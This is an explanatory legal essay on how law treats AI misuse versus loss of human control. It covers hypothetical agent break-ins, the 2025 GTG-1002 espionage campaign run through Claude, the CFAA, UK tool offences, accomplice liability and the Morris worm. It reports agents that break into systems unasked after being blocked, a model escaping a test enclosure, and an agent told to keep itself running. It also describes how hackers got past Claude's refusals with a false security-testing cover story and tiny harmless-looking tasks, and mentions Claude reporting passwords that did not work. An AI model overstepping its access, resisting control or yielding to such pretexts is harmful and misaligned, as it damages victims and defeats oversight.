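# How Law Distinguishes the Misuse of AI from the Loss of Human Control over It

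## Misuse, loss of control and the legal concepts involved

Misuse and loss of control are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) can cause serious harm, and they pose different problems for the law. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by having it write messages for a fraud. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop an AI system. Rules against misuse look much like the rest of criminal law, which forbids certain acts and punishes the people who commit them, but rules against loss of control have to cover harm that perhaps nobody ordered or wanted.

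The difference matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools. A chatbot only answers with text, but an agent can also open a web browser, run code or log in to an account, and it works out the steps as it goes. Three roles are involved, sometimes all filled by one company: the developer, which trains the model; the deployer, which puts the model into use; and the user, who gives it instructions. In 2026, agents belonging to the developer OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, the agent in the Australian case had a research task and broke in after meeting obstacles.

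An ordinary accident is neither misuse nor loss of control. Lawyers in many countries have relied on chatbots that invented cases, and have cited those cases in court documents. *AI and the Law* (2025), a paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses this problem. Most of those lawyers presumably meant no harm, so this is not misuse. They also had not lost control of the chatbot, because they could have checked the citations or closed the program at any time.

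The border between accident and loss of control is less sharp. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It treats everyday unintended behaviour as a reliability problem. If an agent escaped its limits on a Friday and engineers shut it down on Monday, the episode would fall outside this definition, even though nobody could direct or stop the agent over the weekend. A law that adopted the report's threshold would cover only catastrophes, while one with a lower threshold would cover the weekend episode and perhaps many ordinary bugs as well.

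### Where the division comes from

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticised the prevailing habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. They described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. Both categories, they argued, direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or the punishment of culprits. They wanted to add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and competition that made the harm likely.

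One example in *Operational Agency* (2026) is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis for charging the company and charged the human safety driver instead. The paper cites that decision as an example of liability falling on the nearest person, regardless of how much control that person had.

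By 2023 writers had begun to treat loss of control separately from other accidents. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, wrote of severe risks to public safety "via misuse or accident", yet their list of dangerous capabilities included evading human control through deception, which does not fit easily under "accident". Bengio and colleagues now use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. Loss of control has its own chapter under malfunctions, next to reliability. They reviewed evidence published before December 2025, and so before the break-ins of 2026, and judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their severe sense.

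These categories can overlap. Bengio and colleagues themselves point out that someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because he thinks less human control desirable, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Carelessness is also hard to classify. In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one reader placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. Lawyers are used to this middle ground, and several legal concepts exist to deal with it.

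### The basic legal concepts

Most crimes have two parts, the conduct and the mental element, and the prosecutor has to prove both. The conduct is what the defendant did, such as entering someone else's computer without permission. The mental element is the state of mind the offence requires, which may be intent, knowledge of the relevant facts, or recklessness. The Law Commission describes recklessness as being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Someone who opens a colleague's account, honestly believing it is his own, has performed the conduct but lacks the mental element.

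Software cannot be a defendant. An agent can carry out the conduct, but in law it has no mind capable of intent or knowledge. It also lacks legal personality, the status that allows an entity to own property, make contracts, and answer in court under its own name. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the result with the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that the plan was wise and assured him that he could do it. Police later arrested him in royal grounds with a crossbow. Under English law, very little encouragement is enough to make someone an accessory to a crime. Krook cites a 1997 appeal in which the judges thought it would be enough for a husband to say "oh goody" when told of someone's plan to kill his wife. The chatbot could not be guilty, but Krook thinks a human friend who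 had written the same messages probably would have been.

Legislatures could give AI systems legal personality. Companies already have it, as do, in some form, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Law Commission lists filling gaps in liability as one reason to extend it to some AI systems, but warns that developers could use such systems as "liability shields". It also warns that a judgment against software would be meaningless unless the software had its own money to pay it. Krook finds the idea impractical. For now, any liability for what an AI agent does must fall on someone else.

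The party facing liability is often a company, which is a legal person but, like an AI system, has no mind of its own. Courts therefore use attribution, which treats one actor's conduct or state of mind as another's. In general, a company is guilty only if a court can attribute to it the acts and thoughts of a relevant human being. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors. The system learns that false statements sell more investments, and it sends them without any employee reading them. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is an offence in the United Kingdom, but no employee knew of them, so there is no knowledge to attribute to the company. To show recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company was aware of the risk and that taking it was unreasonable, which may be hard if the system had performed well in tests.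 If the prosecutor can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, nobody has committed the offence, even though the system deceived the investors.

For many crimes and most claims for damages, someone must also prove causation, which means showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and was a reasonably foreseeable result of it. An intervening event can break the chain of causation. The classic example is the free and deliberate act of a third person. If a builder carelessly leaves a ladder against a wall and a burglar climbs it, a court may well treat the theft as the burglar's doing alone. An AI agent is not a third person in law, so the classic rule does not fit it. The Law Commission nonetheless thinks defendants might argue that an AI system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause. If courts accepted that argument freely, a company would be less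 likely to be held responsible the less predictable its agent was.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care where one owes a duty of care, and it does not require intent. The Law Commission imagines a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Its makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but the law does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism, and even a very small risk can count as foreseeable. A robot that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby. The family may still lose, because makers who took every reasonable precaution have not breached their duty. It can also be unclear who owed a duty, since one firm may have supplied the data, another the model and a third the surrounding software.

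Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if he was careful. European countries introduced rules of this kind for defective products from the 1980s, partly to place the cost on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. Krook would apply strict liability to users of agents for risks that are common knowledge, and to developers for public harm and systemic risks. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the phrase "responsibility gap" for machines whose behaviour the manufacturer can neither foresee nor control. Strict liability closes this gap by making the manufacturer pay anyway, and the obvious objection is that this is unfair. The Law Commission argues that a gap needs closing only where it defeats the purpose of having liability, since plenty of harm leaves nobody liable even when no machine is involved.

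All these tools work mainly after harm has occurred, although the threat of them may make people careful beforehand. Preventive duties apply earlier. They may require a company to test a model, report on it or keep a means of shutting it down, and a company that neglects them breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. Anderljung and colleagues argued for such duties on the grounds that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. They proposed risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, reporting to a regulator and possibly licences, but conceded that over-regulation could stifle innovation.

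Duties of this kind usually apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators mostly identify by the amount of computation used to train them. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union presumes that a model qualifies from 10²⁵. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for these thresholds and cites a projection that over 200 models will have passed the higher one by 2030.

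### Four break-ins

Suppose that in each of four cases an AI agent enters a hospital-records company's servers without permission and copies patient files. The patients suffer the same loss each time, but the part humans play changes.

In the ordered break-in, a user tells an agent to get into the servers and take the files so that he can sell them, and the agent does so. The user did wrong, and the threat of prison is meant to deter people like him. How well it does so depends on whether he expects to be found. One of Krook's scenarios involves this problem, with an anonymous user whose intentions nobody can establish. Police can step in early if they hear of the plan, and the developer can train its model to refuse such requests and can watch accounts for signs of abuse.

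An AI agent can break into a computer system without being asked to. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect hospital waiting times from public websites. One site blocks the agent, which then finds a staff password exposed online and uses it to enter the site owner's servers. The user ordered nothing unlawful, though he may have ignored a warning, and punishing him would mostly discourage other people from using agents. The deployer may have given the agent more access than the task needed, and the developer may have released a model that it knew would keep going when blocked. Penalties on those two companies could change what they test and what access they allow. Loris Degioanni of the security firm Sysdig told Live Science that an agent's autonomy starts with the tasks, credentials, tools and access that people give it. A rule could govern all of these in advance.

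The test escape involves no outside user. A developer wants to measure how well an unreleased model can hack, so its staff switch off the model's refusals and set it puzzles inside an enclosure, a network that is supposed to have no way out. The model gets out and breaks into the records company to look for something that would help it solve a puzzle. Any wrongdoing would lie in how the developer built and monitored the test. The developer would be a clear target for a penalty and has a good deal to lose. A regulator could also impose conditions beforehand, because the developer chooses when to run the test and knows that it concerns hacking. But heavy penalties for every escape might lead developers to test less, and testing is itself a precaution that Anderljung and colleagues want to require.

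In the fourth case, a person releases an agent and walks away. He downloads a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. He removes its safeguards, rents computers for it, and tells it to make money by any means and keep itself running. Weeks later, the agent attacks the records company and a dozen other targets he has never heard of. He acted wrongly and on purpose, but he chose no victim, and by now he may be unable to stop the agent. Convicting him might deter others without stopping this attack. Acting sooner is difficult because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released it, and people can run it where no one is monitoring. Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, which could allow a prosecution before the agent attacked anyone if someone detected the bypass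 in time.

### A culprit out of reach, or no culprit

The basic difficulty with misuse is that the law may act too late or fail to reach the culprit. In the ordered break-in, the files are gone before anyone starts looking for him, and he may have worked under a false name from a country that will not extradite him. Punishment after the event is a tolerable answer to theft, since most thieves can do only limited damage, but it is a poor answer to a weapon. Anderljung and colleagues worry about models that would let a non-expert design a biological or chemical weapon, and punishing the user afterwards would not save the people it had killed. This is why even laws about misuse tend to cover the developer, who is easier to find and can act before the harm occurs.

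With loss of control, there may be no culprit. Nobody intended a crime in the break-in that no one asked for, and it may be hard to prove that any one person's carelessness led to the stolen files. Some cases have no event to investigate. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. A preventive duty avoids the need to find a guilty mind, but legislators who create a duty to keep control have to define control and specify who should have it.

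There is no agreed definition of control for the law to adopt. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often do not define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that one group can have control while another has lost it. By that definition, even the break-in the user ordered is a loss of control for the hospitals, which wanted to keep their records private, although the agent did exactly what its user told it to do. That may describe the hospitals' position accurately, but a statute that used this definition would be very broad.

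Narrower definitions of loss of control differ over whose control counts. For Bengio and colleagues, a system must be outside *anyone's* control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) ties the term to developers, who have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Suppose a thief copies a model from its developer and runs it skilfully for his own ends. This is loss of control under the developer-based definition, but only misuse under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the thief controls the system. The 2026 paper also separates systems that resist correction from those that are merely unpredictable, because resistance makes recovery much harder. A drafter must decide whether unpredictability alone counts as loss of control, and the legal texts of California and the European Union settle these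 points differently.

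## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude and the law on people who misuse AI

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and describes how it worked. The case is a real and much larger version of the ordered break-in, because people chose the victims, told an agent to get in, and wanted what it found. Criminal law clearly covers such people, but that is of little use unless someone can arrest them.

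### The campaign

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Its investigators concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

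The group worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, and built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, it said that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, and decided which data to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

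Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers got round the training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and each small job looked harmless by itself. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

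The group's persistent activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It named no individuals and reported no arrests. The bans may not have ended every intrusion, because Anthropic found signs that the group had already given other teams its access to some victims' systems.

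Outsiders doubted parts of this account. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that would let other organisations check their systems for the same hackers. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, meaning that established companies would benefit from the rules the senator wanted.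 China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

The complaint about evidence is fair. Anthropic was the main source of the evidence and also had a product to sell, and its report gives outsiders no way to check the attribution to China or the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. The doubt about whether agents could do such work at all is weaker now, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following summer without anyone ordering it. Neither dispute matters much to the operators' guilt, because a hacker who does half the work himself is no more guilty than one who does a tenth of it and leaves the rest to software.

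### Prosecuting the operators

The main American statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* describes it as protecting computers in which there is a federal interest. That sounds narrow, but the statutory term "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. In practice this means almost everything connected to the internet, including many machines outside the United States. govinfo's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* is the official text, and these are the offences in it that matter most for break-ins:

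| Offence | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| National-security information, (a)(1) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, obtaining protected defence or foreign-relations information, and passing it on or keeping it | Knowing access; reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign nation; wilfully passing it on or keeping it |
| Taking information, (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information | Intent as to the access |
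| Government computers, (a)(3) | Accessing a non-public federal computer without authorisation | Intent as to the access |
| Deliberate damage, (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a protected computer | Knowledge as to the sending; intent as to the damage |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and so damaging it | Intent as to the access; recklessness as to the damage |
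| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and so causing damage and loss | Intent as to the access; none as to the damage |

Someone acts "without authorisation" if he has no permission to use the computer at all. He "exceeds authorised access" if he may use the computer but accesses files or areas that are off limits to him, as the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). For a first offence of taking information, the maximum is usually one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

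If one of the GTG-1002 operators were charged with taking information, the prosecutor would have to prove that he meant to access a victim's computer, had no permission, and obtained information by doing so. The operator entered the target's name, approved the break-in and chose which files to keep, so his approvals would be good evidence of intent. His cover story would also help the prosecutor, because someone who pretends to have the owner's permission probably knows he lacks it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that he understood how the model got in.

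The operator would have a weak defence if he argued that the model, and not he, accessed the computers. Hackers have always reached other people's computers through software, and the offence of deliberate damage expressly covers sending a program or a command. Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2, punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he performed it himself. The prosecutor can therefore rely entirely on the operator's own state of mind, without having to resolve the harder problem of whether an agent's apparent intent can count as a company's. The CFAA also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so the operator could be liable even for attacks that failed. Those provisions would probably cover the attacks on most of the 30 or so organisations on the group's list.

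A charge of causing damage is less straightforward. The CFAA defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, and copying a file leaves the original unchanged. But Anthropic reported that the model created backdoors in victims' systems, which a court could well treat as impairing their integrity. If the model had accidentally crashed a server, the prosecutor could still charge the offences that require only recklessness about the damage, or no particular state of mind about it.

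Section 4 of President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to enter or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. The order creates no new offences, as the law firm Linklaters points out in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, so its main effect is on how prosecutors spend their time. It is also worded for cases in which a person uses AI to break in, so it fits GTG-1002 well but is a rather poor fit for an agent that breaks in without being asked.

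### Making the tool illegal

Police who enforce the CFAA usually have to wait until someone at least tries to break into a computer. A legislature can let police act earlier by banning the tools used to commit a crime. The United Kingdom has done this in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* for AI tools that make child sexual abuse images.

Child sexual abuse images were already illegal in the UK, even when computer-generated, but the models used to make them were not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders were further training off-the-shelf image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sold the results at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such material, found an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

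Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years, and the prosecutor does not have to show that the tool produced an image. Someone who possessed or supplied a generator has a defence if he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, but the burden of proving this falls on him. Other defences protect police work, the intelligence services and the media regulator Ofcom, and ministers have a separate power to permit testing. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

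The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in April, but the offence in section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still not in force on 25 August, when the official copy of the section was labelled "prospective". Under the Act's commencement rules, the section takes effect only when the Secretary of State makes regulations to start it.

The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and the wording mostly supports this. Someone can misuse a general image model to produce abuse images, but nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. Parliament has used the same method against "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate pictures of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on those offences.

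Banning a tool works best when it has hardly any legitimate use. Software that finds weaknesses in a network is as necessary to the network's owner as to a thief. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, supplying a hacking tool is an offence only if the supplier intends it for a computer crime or believes that someone is likely to use it for one. The framework that GTG-1002 built around Claude would easily meet this test, but Claude itself would not unless a court held that a company expecting some misuse among its many customers "believes" misuse to be likely. That ruling would also put most makers of security software at risk of prosecution. Krook's proposed offence of knowingly bypassing safeguards avoids this difficulty because it punishes the person who disables a general tool's protections and doesn't restrict the tool itself. GTG-1002 would have committed this offence before it entered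 any network.

### When a supplier becomes an accomplice

A developer that has not committed a crime itself may still be liable for aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit one. Two recent unanimous US Supreme Court decisions, neither involving AI, show how much a supplier must know and do to be liable.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, for which the terrorist group ISIS claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that allows claims against anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. The Court rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken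 part in the attack, and had treated ISIS like any other user. The justices compared them to telephone companies, which do not normally become accomplices when customers arrange drug deals by phone.

The Court also reasoned that the more help a defendant gives, the less proof of a guilty mind may be needed to hold him liable. It did not rule out liability for a supplier who sells something very dangerous or provides an ordinary service in an unusual way. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company had kept selling a doctor far more morphine than any legitimate practice could need.

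In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gunmakers over weapons that had reached drug cartels. A federal statute shields gunmakers from most claims over what criminals do with their products, unless the makers knowingly break the law on selling guns. Mexico argued that this exception applied because the makers had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold to traffickers. The Supreme Court found the allegations too general. An accomplice must act to further the crime and want it to succeed, but Mexico had mostly alleged that the makers knew some dealers were dishonest and failed to supervise them. It had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. Some of the guns seemed designed to appeal to cartel members, but law-abiding buyers might like them too.

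Under these tests, Anthropic was almost certainly not an accomplice before it discovered the campaign. It offered the hackers the same service as everyone else, they lied about what they were doing, and it had trained the model to refuse such requests. But the comparison with Twitter and Smith & Wesson is imperfect. Twitter carried messages for ISIS and a gunmaker's role ends with the sale, while Anthropic's model, by the company's own figures, carried out most of the intrusion. Under *Taamneh*, a plaintiff could use that extensive assistance to make up for weak evidence of knowledge, but probably not for having no such evidence.

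The developer's legal position would change once it discovered the misuse. Suppose a company learns that a customer is using its model to break into a hospital, and keeps serving him because he pays well. The company now knows who the customer is and what crime he is committing, and it supplies the means. This looks much more like the morphine case than like *Taamneh*. A company that leaves the account open for a few days to trace the hacker's partners is in a better position, since it does not want the crime to succeed. A developer that strips the safeguards from a model and advertises it to hackers would be the easiest to hold liable, because the advertisement would be strong evidence of intent.

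Both tests favour companies that don't monitor their customers. A company that monitors carefully will find out about crimes and may have to act on what it learns, while one that keeps no records will rarely know enough to be an accomplice. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed there was a high probability of wrongdoing and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that never looked has at most been negligent, which is not enough to make it an accomplice. Lawmakers who want developers to monitor their customers would need to impose a separate duty to do so.

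### Why lawmakers turn to developers

As far as is publicly known, the operators of GTG-1002 were in no danger of arrest. Hacking groups abroad are often beyond the reach of American police, as Insurance Journal (2026) noted in its coverage of an earlier presidential order on cybercrime, and a government that sponsors hackers has no reason to hand them over. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies, and a decade later none had stood trial. Anonymity is another obstacle for prosecutors, who need to identify a person, whereas a developer can ban an account without knowing who is behind it.

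The Trump administration has looked for ways to act without an arrest. According to ComplexDiscovery, a 2026 presidential memorandum creates a process by which private firms could carry out operations against foreign cybercrime organisations, but it does not itself approve any operation. The memorandum covers criminal organisations, and an espionage unit that works for a government may not count as one.

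Attacks are hard to stop at the outset because many requests to a model are dual-use, meaning they serve lawful and unlawful purposes equally well. Companies regularly pay outsiders to break into their networks and report the weak points. Such a tester may ask a model for the same things as a thief. The only difference is the owner's permission, which the model cannot verify from the conversation. Refusing all such requests would take a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic makes this argument for continuing to develop these capabilities, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. The company has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. It is a reason to check who the customers are, or to watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, rather than ban the subject.

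Anthropic could watch for such patterns because every request passed through its systems. If GTG-1002 had used an open-weight model, there would have been no accounts to ban and perhaps no report. The British image generators came from models of this kind, which offenders could adapt privately. The tool offence allows police to prosecute someone who has such a generator, but they must first find that person.

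The threat of prison is already inadequate for the largest harms, and it is even weaker against a foreign intelligence officer who expects his own government to protect him. If he shut down a country's hospitals for a week, no court could make him pay for the damage.

All of these problems lead lawmakers to focus on the developer, and in the GTG-1002 case the developer stopped the accounts misusing its model. But the CFAA did not require Anthropic to look for the hackers, ban them or publish its findings, and a less careful company could have done none of these things. The problem does not seem to be rare, either. An index of threat reports lists 37 group labels under a misuse report that Anthropic issued in September 2026.

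Lawmakers have begun to impose duties of this kind, though unevenly. The British statute that bans image generators also requires AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright. The American order of June 2026 instead relies on a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive them. Under the order, this framework does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

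The main objection is that makers should not have to answer for their customers' crimes. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in 2026, "We can't be punishing people if they created something lawfully". The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that he wanted the bureau to concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposing a "liability exemption" for AI companies, so the administration did not fully side with developers. Patel's principle has considerable support in legal tradition, since a third person's free choice can break the chain of causation. A supplier that had to pay for every customer's crime might also stop selling useful products.

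The objection is strongest against a rule that makes developers liable whenever a customer does harm, and weaker against a duty to take particular precautions. Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and a bank that neglects this is punished for that failure, whether or not anyone proves that it helped a money launderer. A law could similarly require developers to watch for large-scale hacking, close accounts they know to be criminal and report serious cases. But companies would then have to examine the conversations of many innocent people, nervous developers might turn away honest security testers, and the paperwork would burden small firms most, which was LeCun's complaint.

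Open-weight models are the hardest case for both sides because any duty has to apply before release, when no criminal is using the model yet and perhaps none ever will. A strict duty could keep a useful model from thousands of honest users because of what a few might do with it, while a weak one would leave the police looking for offenders whom nobody can notice.

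## The Morris worm and programs that go further than their makers intended

The hackers behind GTG-1002 chose their victims. Criminal law can also reach someone who releases a program without choosing whom it will affect, and the leading American case is that of Robert Tappan Morris. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it crashed machines across the early internet. He intended it to break into computers but not to crash them. On appeal, the court had to decide whether he was guilty even though he had not intended the crashes.

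### The worm and the trial

Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided his case, said in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that he wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. His worm could enter a computer by exploiting a bug in a common email program or another in a program for looking up users, by guessing passwords, or by using a feature that let people move between trusted machines without a password. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how the program collected information about computers, networks and users and used it to spread, so Morris did not have to pick each target.

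Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm first checked whether a computer already had a copy. But Morris feared that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He expected the extra copies to do little harm, because shutting a computer down killed the worm and people shut most computers down every week or two. But he had badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer.

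Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. But the worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late.

The worm is usually said to have hit about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online, a figure repeated in the FBI's anniversary article *The Morris Worm*. Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that this number had a weak basis. It reportedly came from applying an estimated infection rate of 10 per cent among MIT's machines to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and caused losses of $100,000 to $10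 million. The worm destroyed no files, and most of the losses were in computing and staff time. Experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have made it erase files.

GAO was not sure that the CFAA would cover such a program. Nobody had yet used the act to prosecute a case of this kind, and it did not define "access". Email was a permitted way of sending things to a computer, so a program that arrived through the email system had perhaps entered with authorisation. It was also unclear whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its use.

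A jury nevertheless convicted Morris in January 1990. According to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990), he testified that the worm was an experiment that went out of control because of his programming error. Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

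### What the government had to prove

The main dispute on appeal was over what the word "intentionally" applied to in the offence Congress had written in 1986. The offence covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both the access and the resulting harm, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers. The government argued that it applied only to the access.

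Government lawyers pointed to the comma that separated the two halves. The Second Circuit did not think a comma could settle the matter, since courts had often applied a mental element to later phrases in a statute regardless of punctuation. It looked instead at how Congress changed the text. The 1984 version applied "knowingly" to both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress substituted "intentionally" and put it only before the access. A Senate report explained that the stricter word would spare people whose access was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless", such as someone who stumbles into another person's file. This concern was about how people got into a computer and had little to do with what happened afterwards.

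Some of the legislative history supported Morris. The same Senate report said that the offence was for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House report called it "malicious damage". Morris also argued that other offences in the Act mentioned a mental element twice because each half required a different state of mind. The judges found this plausible, but it did not explain why the 1984 text had repeated "knowingly". They held that the government had to prove Morris intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage. The two reports make the question closer than the result suggests, but it is hard to see why Congress would have dropped the second "knowingly" if it wanted to keep the requirement.

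Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, which this offence did not cover. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and was allowed to send email to other computers on the network. The court replied that instead of sending mail with the email program, he had used a hole in it to get into other computers. The worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. Permission to use one computer was no defence to entering another. The Senate report had given the example of a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to get into one at the FBI.

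The judges treated the worm's break-ins as Morris's own, without asking whether the worm, rather than Morris, had accessed the computers. The legal scholar Kerr describes one possible definition of access, in which a user accesses a computer by sending it a command to perform a task. The worm fits that definition easily because it sent commands that Morris had written, but the definition applies less obviously to an agent that composes its own commands.

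### How Congress graded the damage offences

After *Morris*, someone who deliberately broke into a computer and accidentally caused $1,000 of losses had committed a felony. Congress later made the punishment depend more on the offender's state of mind. In 1994 it rewrote the offence to cover people who knowingly transmit a program and intend it to do damage (*Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill*, 1994). The *National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1996* (1996) replaced that text with three offences, which remain in the CFAA with some later changes.

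Deliberate damage and break-ins that recklessly caused damage both carried up to five years in prison. A break-in that caused damage negligently or by pure accident was a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year.

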